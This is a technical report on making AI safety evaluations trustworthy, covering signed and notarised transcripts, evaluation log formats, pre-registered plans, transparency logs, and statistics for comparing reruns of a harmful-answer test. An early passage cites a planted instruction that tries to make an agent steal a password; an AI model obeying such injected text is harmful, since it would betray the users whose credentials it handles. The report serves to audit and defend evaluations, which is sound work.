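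*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for evidence about AI agents, under which a finding counts as proven only if code or an identified person decided it and the evidence shows what the agent did. A planted instruction to steal a password shows that someone attacked the agent but doesn't show that the agent obeyed. A model's verdict alone can trigger human review of a product but can't block its release, however many model graders agree.

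Bousetouane concedes that simple code can't detect some harms, such as an invented medical fact. It can't detect most harmful answers either, so under these rules a model grader's score would remain unproven until people had checked it. In the example, they could read all 12 answers graded harmful and a random sample of the other 488.

Human grades also cannot be regenerated exactly, because a different expert may disagree and the same expert may change their mind. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) has graders record "pass", "fail" or "cannot be determined" for each criterion, along with the supporting evidence. A domain expert then signs off on the result. The third option means graders don't have to guess, but the evaluator must state how it counts those cases in the score.

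### Showing that the answers came from the developer

A reader can recompute a score exactly even from invented transcripts, so a matching score doesn't show that the transcripts are genuine. The files for *Does the way we write a theory change the program* were hashed and timestamped, but the study acknowledges that a dishonest experimenter could still have sent the model undisclosed requests, partly because the provider doesn't publicly sign its responses.

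The simplest remedy would be for the developer to sign each answer together with its request. *AEX* (2026) proposes a format for this that also covers answers that arrive piece by piece. An evaluator could then no longer invent or edit an answer without the developer's key. According to *AEX*, however, the signature doesn't prove that a particular set of weights produced the answer or that the server added no hidden prompt.

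The evaluator and the model provider could also both sign the record. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for chatbot conversations, because anyone can forge a screenshot or edit exported text, and a company can change the page behind a shared link. In this system, the user and the server jointly sign a Merkle root that covers every conversation in the user's account. If the user asks for a new answer, the old one stays in the record as a separate branch. An evaluator therefore couldn't quietly replace a harmful answer, although it could run the test again from another account. In a prototype, the cryptographic steps took at most a few milliseconds and added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

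Both methods need the developer's help. A third relies on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. When a connection opens, the server proves its identity with a signature, but after that the two sides use shared secret keys. The evaluator could use those keys to encrypt an invented answer, so its own recording of the session can't prove to others what the server sent.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how to solve this with a notary:

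1. The evaluator and the notary open the connection jointly, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. They exchange messages with the developer's server, but only the evaluator can read them.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole session.
4. The evaluator reveals chosen parts, and readers check them against the notary's signature and the server's public key.

The evaluator can show an answer while hiding a dangerous request or its own password for the endpoint. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proves that chosen words appeared in a server's response by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Someone else still has to witness the encrypted traffic, because otherwise the evaluator could encrypt an answer itself and produce the same proof for it.

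| Method | Whose help the evaluator needs | Who could still fake a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs each answer | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator and developer both sign | The developer | The two together |
| Notarised TLS session | A notary | The evaluator and the notary together |

Notarised sessions are the most practical of the three methods when the developer won't cooperate with the evaluator. None of the three prevents the developer from answering with a different model from the one it named.

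To verify any signature or commitment over a model's responses, the evaluator must keep the raw responses, because it covers the exact bytes the server sent. According to UK AISI's guide *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model, plus any errors. Evaluators must turn on an option to keep them all.

### Existing formats

| Format | What it is for | Protection against changes | Main weakness |
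|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | A detailed log of one run | A history of edits, with authors and reasons | Anyone with the file can rewrite it, including the history |
| Every Eval Ever | A common format for results from many sources | An optional hash of the file of individual answers; a rule against altering accepted records | Most sources leave out important settings |
| Evaluation Cards | Summaries that show readers what a result lacks | A link from each score to its source | Depends on what others have reported |
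| Evaluation Context Protocol | A common format for tests of AI agents | None yet | Leaves out what tools returned |
| AIREP exporter | A package of results from one harness | Hashes of the result file and any supporting files | Experimental; relies on the evaluator's own statements about the test |

Inspect's logs come closest to a complete record. If an evaluator corrects a grade, the log keeps the old value, the editor's name and the reason for the change. But the name is only text that the editor typed, and the log has no field for a signature. The evaluator should sign the original log before anyone edits it, then sign each corrected version. Every Eval Ever similarly puts corrections in a new record that points back to the old one.

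Every Eval Ever has fields for most of the settings a reader needs, but they are often empty. Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged across 31 source formats, only 23% of entries recorded the temperature and 27% recorded which service had run the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results, many from the same collection, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields for these details and the developers filled in none.

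These figures probably make careful safety evaluations look worse than they are, because about 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever come from a service that collects results from research papers, and most papers report only a few settings. An evaluator who converts an Inspect log automatically should report many more. Still, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-test combinations had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second record for comparison.

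The Evaluation Context Protocol records the name of each tool an agent used and what the agent sent to it, but not what came back. In the record of a hacking test, a reader could see that the agent tried a password but not whether it worked. The protocol's output is also unsigned, according to its August 2026 paper. Planned additions include signed reports and hashes of the test file, the agent's version and the model's name.

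The AIREP exporter works with LightEval, a Hugging Face harness, and hashes the result file and any accompanying logs and raw answers. The evaluator fills in a separate file with facts that software can't determine, such as the evaluator's independence and level of access. A test marked as not run can never become a pass. The exporter doesn't create any of AIREP's signed records, so evaluators using Abak's system currently have to sign the package by other means.

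Even without a better format, evaluators can keep a full Inspect log with every raw response, build the salted Merkle trees with a short script, and sign an in-toto statement through Sigstore.

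## Commitments before the run and public logs of results

An evaluator that keeps perfect signed records can still mislead readers, for example by running the 500-request test ten times and publishing only the run with the fewest harmful answers.

Suppose the model's true rate of harmful answers is 2.4%. With 500 answers per run, the standard error, which is roughly how far chance moves a measured rate from the true one, is √(0.024 × 0.976 ÷ 500), or about 0.7 percentage points. If results follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the evaluator's best run should average about 1.35%. Counting harmful answers in whole numbers gives almost the same result, 7 out of 500, or 1.4%. The best of two runs would average 2.0%, and the best of fifty about 1.0%.

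Developers can select among versions of a model in the same way, and a well-documented dispute about this concerns a public leaderboard.

### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to look for models that developers were testing before release. They found 10 unreleased variants from Google and 27 from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more from Meta on the site's leaderboard for images. A developer could publish only its best variant's score and keep the rest private.

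To estimate the gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants average 1,200 points. They report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in the summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. They also submitted models to the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

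LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that this choice alone determined the size of the gain. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It added that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap, and that any developer may test several variants under a policy it published in March 2024. It planned to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

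LMArena is right about the simulation, which shows that selection raises scores but can't show by how much on the real site. The overlapping error ranges are a weaker defence, because a developer who picks the best of several scores is exploiting that kind of chance variation. New votes gradually correct a lucky score on the Arena, but a safety evaluation usually has no such correction because the evaluator publishes one figure and doesn't update it.

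Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena permanently publish every result and limit how many private variants can be tested at once, for example to three. The Arena could enforce both rules because it runs every test itself. No outside body sees every run of a safety evaluation, so evaluators need another way to show that they haven't picked the best run to report.

### Registering a plan before the test

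Medicine faced this problem with drug trials, and most countries now require researchers to register a trial's methods and planned analysis in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. They note that developers reporting on their latest models disclose very little about whether they ran other tests and left them out.

For the 500-request test, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

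1. It writes a plan that fixes the requests, the model's name and settings, the harness, the grader, the number of runs, the rules for retries and exclusions, and the formula for the score.
2. It hashes the plan with a random salt and signs the hash.
3. An independent timestamping service signs the hash together with the current time.
4. The evaluator enters the hash in a public log and gets a receipt.
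5. It runs the test as many times as the plan specifies.
6. It enters the hash of the signed evaluation record in the log, with a reference to the plan, whatever the result.
7. It reveals the plan and the salt, so that readers can compare the plan with the record.

An evaluator whose plan specifies one run can't report the best of ten without breaking the plan, and readers will expect all ten results if it specifies ten.

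The evaluator also needs to commit to the formula before the run, because the same data can produce very different headline results. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time because few posts do, but one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. In the safety test, an evaluator that ran every request ten times could likewise choose to report the rate per answer (2.4%) or the rate per request (22%).

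Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to change the plan, provided they document and justify each change. For example, in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, the researchers recorded the hashes of the system, data, scoring program and hypotheses before each test. After freezing the third plan, they found a measurement flaw in earlier tests, so they amended it about 22 hours later. They state that they had not yet read any answers or scores from the third test, and they kept the original measures alongside the new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly reports that its researchers discarded and reran two episodes because the computer had gone to sleep.

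### Showing that the run came after the plan

A timestamp on a plan proves that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the test came later. An evaluator could run the test ten times on Monday, register a plan for a single run on Tuesday, and then present the best of Monday's results as if it came from a run on Wednesday.

*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) tries to show that its rules were set before the run. The rules were saved in Git 18 seconds before the run started, and the run's log contains the identifier of that saved version and a note that there were no unsaved changes. The paper argues that faking this order would mean fabricating hours of output and millions of tokens. That overstates the difficulty, because a dishonest evaluator could take a genuine log from an earlier run and edit only the identifier.

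A stronger method is to include in each request a value that didn't exist until the plan was logged. The evaluator could hash the log's receipt with a secret salt and send the result as a request number, which would look random to the developer. If the developer signs each request together with its answer, or a notary witnesses the session, the evaluator can't add the number afterwards. Once the evaluator reveals the salt, readers can confirm that every request was sent after the plan was logged.

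A small format called PRML already covers the first steps. The evaluator writes nine fields, such as the measure, the dataset and the pass mark, into a file, hashes it and gets an independent timestamp. The evaluator can also enter the hash in Sigstore's public log. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an add-on that compares an Inspect log with the registered plan and distinguishes a run that missed the pass mark from one whose settings changed. PRML is still one person's work. In *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, its creator seeks funding for outsiders to check, among other things, whether two programs could turn the same plan into different bytes.

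### How a transparency log works

An evaluator that published commitments only on its own website could delete the ones it regretted. It could also commit to ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anyone who reads a transparency log can detect both tricks.

The model for such logs is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's web address to a public key. Certificate authorities issue these files, and a careless or hacked authority could give a thief a certificate for the bank's address. The authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

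These logs use Merkle trees, and the operator signs the root. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, just as a few hashes show that one transcript belongs to an evaluation record. In a log of a billion entries, each proof needs only about 30 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose a log has four entries, one of them the evaluator's plan, and two more arrive. The operator hashes the two new entries into a combined hash, h56, then hashes the old root with h56 to get the new root. A reader who kept the old root needs only h56 to repeat this step and check the result against the new root. If the operator had altered or removed the evaluator's plan, the operator could not find an h56 that produces the new root from the old one.

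The operator can still cheat by keeping two logs, showing the evaluator one that contains the plan and everyone else one that doesn't. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check. To detect this split view, people who have seen different versions must compare roots.

Outside witnesses can do this routinely. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps a record of the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. Suppose readers accept only roots signed by at least three of five named witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Witnesses don't judge the entries, so someone else must read the log to notice problems such as an evaluator registering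 the same test ten times.

Running a log has become cheaper. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, would close its older logs by 28 February 2026 and use only a newer design. According to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, the first log of the new kind costs about $10,000 a year to run. A log of AI evaluations should cost less because it would have far fewer entries.

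### A general standard for logs

The IETF, which develops internet standards, has extended the idea to other signed statements in a project called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The main standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), was published in June 2026. A SCITT service checks the signature on a statement, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that readers can check without contacting the service.

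A statement can contain just a hash of the evaluator's plan, so the evaluator can register the plan without revealing it. The service must publish its admission rules in the log, and for evaluations those rules could require every result to refer to an earlier plan. Each statement names its subject, so if the evaluator always uses the same subject for tests of model-x, readers can list every plan and result it has registered for that model. An evaluator can also register the same statement with several services to avoid depending on one operator.

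According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a standard set of commands for using these services was in final editing by late November 2026, and a receipt format for one type of log was due for a decision on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents, many about records of AI agents' actions. One, from September, adapts PRML to SCITT, and another, from October, covers measurements by third parties. These are proposals by individuals and have no official standing. Evaluators can use the general standard now, but they have no agreed format for their plans and results.

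### Keeping the test secret

An evaluator can commit to the 500 requests without revealing them by putting the root of a salted Merkle tree in the plan. It can later open a few requests to the public, all of them to a regulator, or the whole set once it has retired the test. The same method works for grading instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a different way to keep scoring rules secret but checkable, for a public agency that uses AI to score grant applications. The agency runs the model on secure hardware, which signs a report of the model and rules it loaded. Applicants can't see the rules, so they can't tailor their applications to them, but an auditor can check that the agency used the rules it had declared.

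An evaluator that regrets its choice of requests could refuse to open its commitment, or say that it has lost the salts. The plan should therefore set a date for opening and name an outsider who holds a copy of the requests and salts.

Outsiders can't rerun a test whose questions are secret. For dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions and hiding only the answers. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers, using each question as the salt. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their own answers. An auditor, who never sees an answer in plain text, publishes only the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree, along with the hashes. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answer to a question and comparing the hash with the published one.

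Checking answers by comparing hashes works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. It can't replace a grader in the 500-request test, where a harmful answer can take many forms.

The main weakness is that anyone can guess an answer and check it against the hash. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. The salt is not secret, so it only stops attackers from reusing one precomputed table of hashes across questions. Bricman's main defence is a slow hash that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand. Attackers can also use a language model to rank the candidates. If the right name is among the first hundred, one core can find and confirm it in under two hours. Bricman replies that a model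 that ranks the answer so highly already has some of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make the search unattractive. That defence weakens as models get better at ranking answers.

### Runs that never enter the log

A log contains only what people enter in it. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only who made it, and that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise readers to reject statements without receipts.

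This advice works well for certificates, because a thief gains nothing from a certificate that browsers reject. It works less well for evaluations, because an evaluator that runs a test ten times and discards nine of the runs never meant to show those nine to anyone, and loses nothing if readers would have rejected them. Linking each request to a registered plan helps, since the evaluator can no longer reuse an earlier run. It would have to register a new plan for each attempt, and readers could count the plans unless it registered them under several names.

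The developer's endpoint receives every request, so it could number an evaluator's requests in order and sign the number with each answer. If the published record covers requests 3,001 to 3,507, readers can ask what happened in the first 3,000. A simpler option is a metered account, with the developer signing a statement of total use. One run of the 500-request test with seven retries should show 507 requests, whereas ten such runs would show about 5,070.

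An evaluator could avoid both counts by opening a second account or reaching the same model through a cloud provider. A special account also makes it easier for the developer to give the evaluator a more cautious model. To prevent this, the evaluator could use an ordinary account, include a salted hash of the account's name in the plan, and ask for the signed total only after the run.

The developer may also want the same false result as the evaluator. The developer's count of runs is useful against an evaluator tied to a rival, who might publish the worst of ten runs. But if the evaluator publishes the most flattering run, the developer benefits and has little reason to reveal the other nine. An independent relay that passes on all the requests could count the runs instead, although the evaluator could still bypass it.

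Evaluators also need a rule for runs they register but don't finish. An endpoint may fail halfway, or the money may run out, but an evaluator could also stop a run because the first 200 answers look bad. The plan should set a deadline for results, and the evaluator should log any abandoned run with the reason and the partial transcripts. If the deadline passes without a result, readers can assume that it was probably bad.

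*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* goes further by deducting part of a fixed error budget for every audit that starts, even if nobody completes it. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the ten attempts split a total budget of 5% equally, each is allowed only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, and the overall chance stays below 5%. The protocol relies on an independent authority to record attempts before they start, and on the model provider's records to reveal any that are missing.

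None of these counts includes tests that a developer runs on its own computers before inviting an evaluator. The reporting template from Reuel and colleagues includes a question about whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, but for in-house tests, readers can rely only on what the developer reports.

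## What counts as the same result when a model's answers vary

Suppose an evaluator registers its plan, runs the 500-request test once and publishes a complete signed record with 12 harmful answers, a rate of 2.4%. A second evaluator sends the same requests to the same model and finds 21, or 4.2%. Someone may have cheated, or the model may have changed, but chance could also explain the gap. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know how much results normally vary and why.

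### Why the same request gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the serving software picks each token partly at random. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most serving software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature multiplies the random numbers, so at temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the scores never changed, a fixed seed would give the same answer every time, even at a high temperature.

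The scores do change slightly, because computers store them as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up.

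On a shared service, this order can depend on other customers' requests. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. Its graphics processors (GPUs) run small programs called kernels, many of which divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. With one request in the batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, computing ((a + b) + c) + d.

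*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that a model's answers vary mainly because batch sizes change. It argues that the common explanation, that a GPU's processing units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. A GPU that multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times got exactly the same result every time. Changing batch sizes are not the only cause of variation. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one request at a time at temperature zero and still got different answers until they switched off one of NVIDIA's standard routines. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the answer.

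Many large models also vary because they use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, a token's route can depend on what other customers sent, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. In some designs the experts choose the tokens, and according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) some tokens then get no expert. Routing each token separately avoids this problem, but *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) proves that a small error in the scores can still switch a token to a different expert when its two best experts score almost equally. A rounding difference could therefore send the token through different weights.

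Agents magnify all these differences, because each action affects what the model reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero that began with the same 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

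### Temperature zero on a shared service

Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed removes only the deliberate randomness from a model's answers. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

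Most such changes don't affect a safety score, but some do. When Qi and colleagues changed the shape of the batch around 188 requests, the model issued a different command to an outside program for two of them. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, the verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) still changed for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Some of those changes came from the grader, which was also a language model.

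Developers promise only limited repeatability. In its *Advanced usage* guide, OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" answers to customers who keep the seed and every other setting the same. Each response can include a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its serving set-up. OpenAI says this may happen a few times a year. But Microsoft warns customers that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

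Evaluators are also losing these controls. A user reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and doesn't offer it in another. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so an evaluator can't set it to zero.

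*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against using temperature zero merely to reduce noise. If a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time at its normal temperature, a test at temperature zero could record a refusal every time. The result would be more repeatable but wouldn't describe the model as customers use it.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman request, but the model ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary kernels. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)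 reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a free program for serving models. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so answers can repeat exactly even above temperature zero.

By late 2026, evaluators could do this on a wide range of hardware. The *Batch Invariance* page for vLLM, another free serving program, lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. vLLM still labels the feature beta, and evaluators should check it on their own computers. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version with several small models in *Batch-invariance*, and none gave batch-invariant results.

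The slowdown can be much worse on a busy server. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut a server's text output by up to 74%. Their own system reads each prompt separately, then always generates text in batches of the same size, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more text than the batch-invariant kernels. Qi and colleagues fix the batch's shape only around requests that must be repeatable. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), LLM-42 generates text quickly, checks it and goes back if the check fails, but only for requests that need it. A developer could use one of these selective methods to give evaluators repeatable answers without slowing down every other customer.

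Exact repetition still requires the same equipment. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to one type of chip, software version, number format and way of dividing the model among GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) ran the same mathematics problems on a model split across one, two, four and eight GPUs. The outputs differed every time, and batch-invariant kernels don't solve this. To allow exact repetition, an evaluation record therefore needs to include the type and number of GPUs and the version of the serving software. For a closed model, only the developer or host can supply these details.

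### Three standards for a rerun

The strictest standard requires a second tester to rerun the model and get identical tokens, so even one altered word in the original record would be detectable. The tester needs the weights, the seeds, the same chips and software, and a method that prevents batching from changing the output. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it gives access to the weights can do this.

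Under the second standard, two results are the same if their tokens agree within a numerical tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues feed the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and check each token given the recorded text before it, because in a newly generated answer one different token can change everything after it. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match the copy's own choice. For the others, the checker measures how far the recorded token's total fell short of the highest one. A shortfall of 0.125 could easily come from rounding, but one of 10 would be very suspicious. The checker averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on acceptable equipment. This replay still requires the weights and seeds, but it can run on different chips.

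The third standard requires scores to agree statistically. To apply it, the second tester needs only the requests, the grading instructions and ordinary access to the endpoint, so it is usually the only standard that outsiders can apply to a closed model.

| Standard | What the second tester needs | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tokens | Weights, seeds, settings, and the same chips and software | A single altered token |
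| Tokens within a tolerance | Weights, seeds, settings and a set of honest runs for comparison | An invented passage, or a small difference that persists over many tokens |
| Scores that agree statistically | The requests, settings, grader and access to the endpoint | A change in the score too large for chance to explain |

### Twelve harmful answers, then 21

The first evaluator found 12 harmful answers in 500, a rate of 2.4% with a standard error of 0.68 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that rate, from 1.1% to 3.7%. This method works badly near zero. For example, with two harmful answers in 500, the interval would include negative rates. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, avoids this by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true rate. It includes every rate whose distance from the observed 2.4% is at most 1.96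 of its own standard errors, which gives about 1.4% to 4.1%.

The second evaluator's 4.2% is just outside that range, but it has its own standard error of 0.90 points. If the two runs are independent samples, the standard error of their difference is √(0.68² + 0.90²), or 1.13 points. The 1.8-point gap is 1.6 times that standard error (z = 1.6), below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 11% of the time, so the rerun doesn't refute the first result.

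It doesn't confirm the first result either. If the true rates behind the two runs were 2.4% and 4.2%, a pair of 500-answer runs would detect the difference only about 36% of the time. Each run would need about 1,550 answers for an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power).

### Repeated and related requests

Those calculations assume that each evaluator drew its own requests. Both evaluators used the same 500, so a reader with the individual grades can compare the runs request by request (a paired analysis). The useful requests are those that got a harmful answer in only one run. If the model, settings and grader stayed the same, each of these was equally likely to get its harmful answer in the first run or the second.

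Two sets of grades could lie behind the same totals:

| | Harmful in both runs | Only in the first | Only in the second | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 | 9 | 18 | 12% |
| Case B | 10 | 2 | 11 | 2% |

Both cases give totals of 12 and 21. Case A is consistent with chance, but case B is good evidence that something changed between the runs. A reader who saw only the totals couldn't distinguish the two cases.

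Pairing helps because part of the uncertainty in a score comes from which questions the evaluator chose. Miller separates this from the variation in a model's answers to a given question, and shows that using the same questions twice removes the shared part from the difference between the two scores. The benefit is greatest when a few requests cause most of the harmful answers, and there is none if every request has the same 2.4% chance of producing one. Larsen's results suggest that the risk is usually uneven. For one model, 89% of requests about copyright got unstable verdicts, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same verdict, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

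Related requests make a score less certain than it looks. Suppose the 500 requests cover 100 subjects, each worded in five ways. If the model gave the same result for all five wordings of each subject, the evaluator would have only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 1.53 points instead of 0.68. Clustered standard errors correct for this by measuring how strongly results within a group are correlated. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one in a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger in another test.

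*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their rewordings, and measures how much the score varies. The paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles both paired and clustered results, so evaluators don't need to write the calculations themselves.

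Repeated answers to one request also form a group, so ten answers to each of 500 requests don't amount to 5,000 independent results. In an example from Miller where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Further repeats can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

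### Showing that two results agree

Showing that two results agree requires an equivalence test. The second evaluator's run doesn't confirm the 2.4% just because the difference wasn't statistically significant, since a small enough test will almost never find a significant difference.

Before the rerun, the evaluators choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 2 percentage points. Afterwards they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the runs. The results count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points. This amounts to two tests, each with a 5% risk of error, one to rule out a large fall and the other a large rise.

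If the 12 and 21 harmful answers are treated as independent samples, the interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 3.7 points. It includes zero, so the runs don't differ significantly, but it also extends beyond 2 points, so they don't count as equivalent. If the rerun had instead found 13 harmful answers, with five requests getting harmful answers in both runs, seven only in the first and eight only in the second, the paired interval would run from −1.1 to 1.5 points, and the runs would count as equivalent.

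The evaluators must fix the margin in advance because they could otherwise pick one just wide enough to pass. Two points is a loose margin for a rate of 2.4%, but a tighter one requires more requests. If 3% of requests get different grades in the two runs and the true rates are equal, the evaluators need about 640 requests for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 2,570 with a margin of 1 point.

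*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Models with similar scores can also differ on many individual answers. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong.

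Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points at that level of disagreement would take 2,730 problems. This is too few, because the formula accounts for only one of the two tests that the results must pass. With 2,730 problems, two equally good versions would pass both tests only about 60% of the time. Reaching the 80% pass rate that Singh intended would take about 3,780 problems.

### Long agent tasks

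One run of an agent can take hours, so evaluators often can't do many. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, at two temperature settings. The highest and lowest scores from runs with the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread. They calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents typically takes nine complete runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

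An overall score can be stable even when the results on individual tasks aren't. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent with the same setup. The overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. A second evaluator who repeated just a few scenarios could easily get different results.

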